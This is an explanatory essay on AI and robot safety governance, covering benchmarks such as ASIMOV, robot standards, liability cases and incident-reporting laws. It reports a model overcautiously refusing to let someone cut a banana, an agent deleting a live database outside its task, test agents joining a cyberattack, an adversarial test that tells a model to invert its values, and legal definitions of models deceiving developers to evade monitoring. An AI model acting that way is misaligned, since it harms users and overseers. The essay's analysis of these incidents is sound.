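Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call this kind of problem semantic safety, because it depends on what things are and what they mean to people. They work at Google DeepMind, and they built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test whether AI models can judge it. The part that uses pictures was made in four steps:

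1. The researchers took ordinary pictures from videos that robots and people had recorded in homes and offices.
2. An AI model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator put it into the picture.
3. The model wrote several contexts for each picture, with good and bad instructions for each context. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a robot butler clearing the table.
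4. The model wrote rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

Another part of the benchmark came from hospital reports of injuries. People then voted on whether instructions were undesirable, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match their votes.

The researchers also combined the rules into "constitutions", which are lists of rules in plain language that go in front of the model's prompt. To improve a rule, they had a model invent a situation in which the rule gave the wrong result, amend the rule to cover it, and repeat. They compared 339 constitutions, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had a normal test and an adversarial one, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad but still to obey its constitution. The table gives some of the scores, in percent:

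| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement from 58.6% to 84.3% comes from the adversarial test, in which a model without a constitution had nothing to obey except the instruction to reverse its values. That model also had to answer a vaguer question, whether an instruction was undesirable, while models with a constitution had to say whether it broke a rule. In the normal test, the best constitution added only four points, and the model still disagreed with people in about one case in eight. That constitution is also as long as a short novel, which makes it slow to use and hard to check.

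A model can misapply a written safety rule, a kind of failure that doesn't occur with a physical fence. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let somebody cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues note that a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" should still work well when someone has corrupted the model's values, because following it doesn't require knowing what is good. They suggest such a rule for factories but expect general-purpose robots to need more general ones.

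They also tried a second model as a check on the first. The test used seven commands that attackers had already got a self-driving system to produce, such as driving into a pedestrian. The second model caught five of them with no constitution or special prompting, and all seven with either a good constitution or a prompt that made it reason and warned it about tricks. This is encouraging, though seven commands are very few, and the attackers had not been trying to fool the second model.

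### Knowing the danger and acting on it

The second version of the benchmark, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), found a gap much like the one between a chatbot's refusals and its tool calls. Given written descriptions of risky situations, the three best models named the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score on questions about how an action would affect the risk was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate at recognizing risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate.

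The hardest test drew on ISO's robot standards. The prompt told the model its physical limits, for example that it needed two arms for anything over 10 kilograms and couldn't lift anything over 20. The user then asked it to point to whichever objects in a picture it could handle. Depending on the model, the answer included a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A model can repeat a weight limit correctly and still point to an object that is too heavy, because it has to estimate the weight from a picture.

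Those models are now out of date, but recent ones still often make mistakes in such judgments. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 single moments and 540 longer sequences. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the reference models, made a completely correct decision in 56.1% of the single moments and 61.5% of the sequences. The tests are different, so comparing their scores can't show whether models have improved since 2025.

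Robot researchers have also had to decide what counts as a refusal. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) describes a test in simulated homes that records harm if a dangerous condition occurs at any step, even if the model refuses afterwards. Some robot models produce only movements and can't refuse in words, so the test counts them as refusing only if the gripper touches nothing and stays within three centimeters of where it started. A test of software agents could easily record harm the same way, by checking the database before reading the agent's reply.

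In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work and calls other programs to move it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also announced a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, of whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, objects that the test examines the model and doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. ISO's committee had reached a similar view of cobots when it stopped treating the arm alone as collaborative.

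The new model can also act somewhat like a gate. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. ISO's monitored stop does much the same but relies on a safety function. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's limits, forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

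## Who sets and enforces limits on action?

Google itself wrote the ban on using Gemini Robotics ER 2 for safety-critical work, and can change it. Makers of industrial robots have less freedom, although no American law sets a speed limit for robot arms. OSHA's web page *Robotics* states that the agency has no specific standards for the robotics industry. It lists the industry's own standards, with a note that they aren't OSHA regulations.

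### Voluntary standards with legal effects

Committees drawn largely from the industry write the robot standards, which are voluntary but still bind companies indirectly. A factory can put the standard into its contract with the company that installs the robot, which OSHA's technical manual describes as the usual way to make sure an installation is safe. The manual, which OSHA wrote for its inspectors, relies heavily on the standards. Federal law also requires employers to protect workers from serious hazards that their industry recognizes, and a published standard is good evidence that the industry recognized the hazard.

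The standards divide the work among three parties:

- The maker supplies a robot that meets the standard, along with the information people need to run and maintain it safely.
- The integrator, which combines the robot with its tool and the machines around it, assesses the risks of that particular job, ideally together with the employer and the workers.
- The employer checks the result, trains people and keeps the installation as safe as it was on the first day.

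Most of the safeguarding falls on the maker and the integrator, who can still change the design. An employer that assembles a robot cell itself also takes on the integrator's duties.

American employers must tell OSHA within eight hours when a worker dies in a workplace accident. OSHA can then inspect the plant and fine the employer. NIOSH, which investigated the 1984 death in Michigan, can't fine anyone, but it publishes its findings. Any plant with a similar robot could therefore read about the danger of being trapped between the arm and the pole.

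### The Williams family's suit

Robert Williams died at Ford's casting plant in 1979, seven years before the United States had a robot standard, so a jury had to decide whether the machine had been safe enough. His widow, Sandra Williams, sued Litton, which had designed and built the storage system, and several other companies, but not Ford. Workers' compensation law gives an injured worker or the family set benefits regardless of fault, and generally bars them from suing the employer.

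In August 1983 the jury deliberated for two and a half hours, according to the Computer History Museum, and awarded the family $10 million. It found Litton liable for negligence and breach of an implied warranty. "Our equipment was not at fault," a Litton spokesman said in an Associated Press story, which The Michigan Daily ran as *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983). Litton later settled for less than the award. According to Sullivan in the appeals court opinion, the settlement stipulated that Litton did not admit that it was negligent or that the verdict was proper.

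Litton then tried to get the money back from Ford. It argued that Ford had broken its promises to train its workers properly and to let nobody into the storage area unless the lockout was on. The appeals court rejected the claim in 1987, and the Michigan Supreme Court did the same in December 1989, almost 11 years after Williams died. The family had sued Litton for Litton's own fault, so Litton couldn't make Ford repay the full amount, and the compensation law protected Ford from having to pay a share. Litton could have recovered its money if Ford had expressly agreed in their contract to cover such claims, but Ford hadn't.

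The courts therefore never decided whether Ford had done what Litton alleged. Litton, the robot's maker, bore the cost of the suit even though, by its account, Ford could have prevented the death by using the lockout. The verdict gave robot makers a good reason to build in safeguards, but it didn't establish which safeguards would have been enough. A standard can specify them, which is one reason a manufacturer might want one.

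### Who is the integrator of a software agent?

The same three roles exist for software agents, and in the PocketOS accident a different company filled each one. Anthropic made the model, Cursor built the agent around it, and PocketOS used the agent. A fourth company, Railway, ran the service that carried out the deletion.

| Robot role | Software counterpart | Comparable duty | What is unclear |
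|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Model developer | Test how the model behaves with tools, and publish its limits | Who repeats the tests on a customer's system when the model changes |
| Integrator | Company that builds the agent | Assess the risks of the job and install safeguards | How to assess a job it has never seen |
| Employer | Company or person using the agent | Grant narrow permissions, keep backups, supervise | How much a user without expertise has to know |

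The integrator's duty is the hardest to assign. A robot integrator assesses one cell, with its particular walls and posts, but Cursor sells the same agent to everyone and could not have known that a PocketOS file contained a token for the whole Railway account. If OSHA's rule for robots applied, anyone who connected an agent to their own systems would be an integrator and have to do a full risk assessment. That seems reasonable for a bank, but it is a lot to ask of someone like Alexey Grigorev, who was moving a website. It would probably be fairer to make the agent's builder responsible for safe defaults, such as an enabled sandbox, and users responsible for any protections they turn off.

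Another gap is in reassessing risk after a change. A factory that fits a new tool to a robot has to repeat the risk assessment. An agent's builder can replace its model overnight, and the user may not know to reassess the risk.

Some companies hold two roles, as Anthropic does with Claude and Claude Code, which leaves fewer parties to blame each other. Companies in separate roles can each blame the next, as Litton blamed Ford. Perlo and colleagues raise the same problem for AI-controlled machines and call for clearer liability rules. Their example is a highly autonomous robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake.

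The European Union has partly done this. Its new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after December 9, 2026. But it compensates people for lost data only if they didn't use the data professionally, so a company in PocketOS's position couldn't claim for its bookings.

### What California and New York want reported

Neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI gives duties to all three roles. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, points out that it applies to model developers rather than "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users either, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *From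 Transparency to Oversight*.

Both laws cover developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers have to report any "critical safety incident", which both laws define as one of four things:

1. Somebody gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury.
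2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

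This is a very high threshold. The 41 American robot deaths that Layne found over 26 years would together fall short of it. If an AI agent repeated Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million, that would be less than half of what the definition requires. The database deletions of 2025 and 2026 were far below the threshold. Even a $2 billion loss wouldn't count if it came from a mistake by an agent that stayed under control, because mistakes aren't on the list.

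A single injury is enough under the third category, but neither law defines losing control. The fourth requires deception but no injury. These categories can be hard to apply, as shown by the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which 700 of OpenAI's test agents joined. No human directed the cyberattack, but nothing suggests that it did $1 billion in damage. To fit the fourth category, the agents would have had to deceive OpenAI itself, and lawyers could argue about whether cheating on a hacking test counts as deceiving it.

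The definitions used to be broader. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists late amendments that narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The state then rewrote the bill to match California's law.

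Hochul had a point, because almost any agent does some things nobody requested. But the older wording came much closer to describing what happened at PocketOS.

The two laws differ more in their reporting deadlines. A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Both laws allow 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

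Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each state will publish an anonymized yearly summary, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but engineers at other companies won't get the kind of detail NIOSH gave its readers when it published the measurements of a gap in a safety rail.

### Limits that developers write themselves

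Both laws also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. The company chooses the thresholds and precautions itself, but publishing them lets outsiders object.

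Under New York's act, a company that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so a family like the Williamses would have to rely on older laws, which the act leaves in place. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

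New York is still hiring the people who will enforce the RAISE Act. In September, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the state's AI oversight office (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, and the largest developers have until January 1 to register (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

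Spangler writes that Hochul has said the state could also require an AI "kill switch". That would be a limit on action, which the current law mostly lacks, but it would have come too late to help PocketOS.

### Stop buttons in Europe, identity checks in America

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and the system must then halt in a "safe state", a term also used in machine engineering.

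The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A deployer that substantially changes a high-risk system becomes its provider, much as an employer that builds its own robot cell becomes the cell's integrator. But an agent that manages a car rental company's database isn't a high-risk use, so the Act doesn't require it to have a stop button. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products.

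The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, focuses more on action than any of the other laws here. Unlike OSHA's rules, it binds makers directly. A control system that can change its own behavior must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct such a machine at any time, and an outside body must check safety components that use machine learning to change their own behavior.

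A program with no moving parts isn't a machine, so the regulation doesn't cover software agents. But its rule would be easy to adapt to them. For example, PocketOS's agent had a task in the staging environment, and deleting the live database was clearly outside that task. Both EU laws can apply at once to robots that run on AI, and Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap created confusing and tangled requirements.

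The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. One proposed project covers identity and authorization, meaning how a service can identify which agent is calling, whom it is working for and what it may do. This is very close to what was missing at Railway, which accepted a token without identifying who was using it.

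NIST can't make anyone follow its guidance. But California and New York require companies to explain in their safety frameworks how they take national and international standards into account, so a finished standard for agents would gain some legal weight, much as the robot standards did.

The table sorts the rules by what they mainly examine:

| Rule | Outputs, capabilities or actions? | Who has duties |
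|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Capabilities beforehand; afterwards, mainly actions that do extreme harm | Model developers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mainly capabilities | Model developers |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Outputs and actions, depending on the use | Providers and deployers |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Actions | Mainly makers of machines |
| NIST's work on agents | Actions | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

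### Is it too early for standards?

Supporters of early standards want a shared minimum. A small company that buys an agent can't test it properly, but it could ask for one that meets a standard, and a court could compare the agent with that standard after an accident. Perlo and colleagues favor standards led by industry because they can offer some clarity until laws and treaties are in place.

Opponents worry that a standard written now would lock in today's immature practice, and the history of robots gives some support for this. The speed limit for robots during programming, which Helander and Karwan considered arbitrary in 1987, is still in use, and ISO kept its old force limits in 2025 despite measurements suggesting that several were too high. But an arbitrary speed limit that every inspector can check is much better than none, and the standards did change enough to allow robots to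 work outside cages.

The other objection is that standards favor established companies. The latest revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, and a start-up can't easily spare an engineer for that long. An employee of a robot maker led the work, though this doesn't prove that the standard is biased, because many of the people who understand robots work for companies that sell them. California and New York deal with the problem by exempting smaller developers from most of the duties, but this leaves those developers' models largely unsupervised.

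American factories used robots for 25 years before the country had a standard for them, but this history is weak evidence about when to write a standard. At least two workers died in that time, although fences and interlocked gates already existed, which suggests the standard came too late. However, there were few robots in the 1960s, and a committee meeting then would have had almost no accidents to learn from. Deaths also continued after the voluntary standard was introduced, and nobody can say how many there would have been without it. The history is even weaker evidence for software, which spreads much faster. A bad default reaches every user of an agent within days, and so does a correction, as when Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, whereas each fence around a robot has to be fixed separately.

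Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a middle way that starts with transparency and gathers evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. This is sensible as long as the right evidence comes in. Robot committees learned from single deaths and near misses, but the state laws mostly require reports of catastrophes, so regulators could still know very little after years about how agents delete databases. Requiring reports of smaller accidents, from the companies that build and use agents as well as from model developers, would fill this gap, but it would also mean far more paperwork for companies that have never had a safety department.

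Rules that don't depend on which model an agent uses could come sooner than others, because they should go out of date slowly. Examples include requiring that deletions be reversible for 48 hours or that an agent have no access to the backups. A passing score on a test of model behavior or a threshold based on computing power could be out of date within months. California has planned for outdated thresholds by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The last two editions of ISO's robot standard, by comparison, were 14 years apart.
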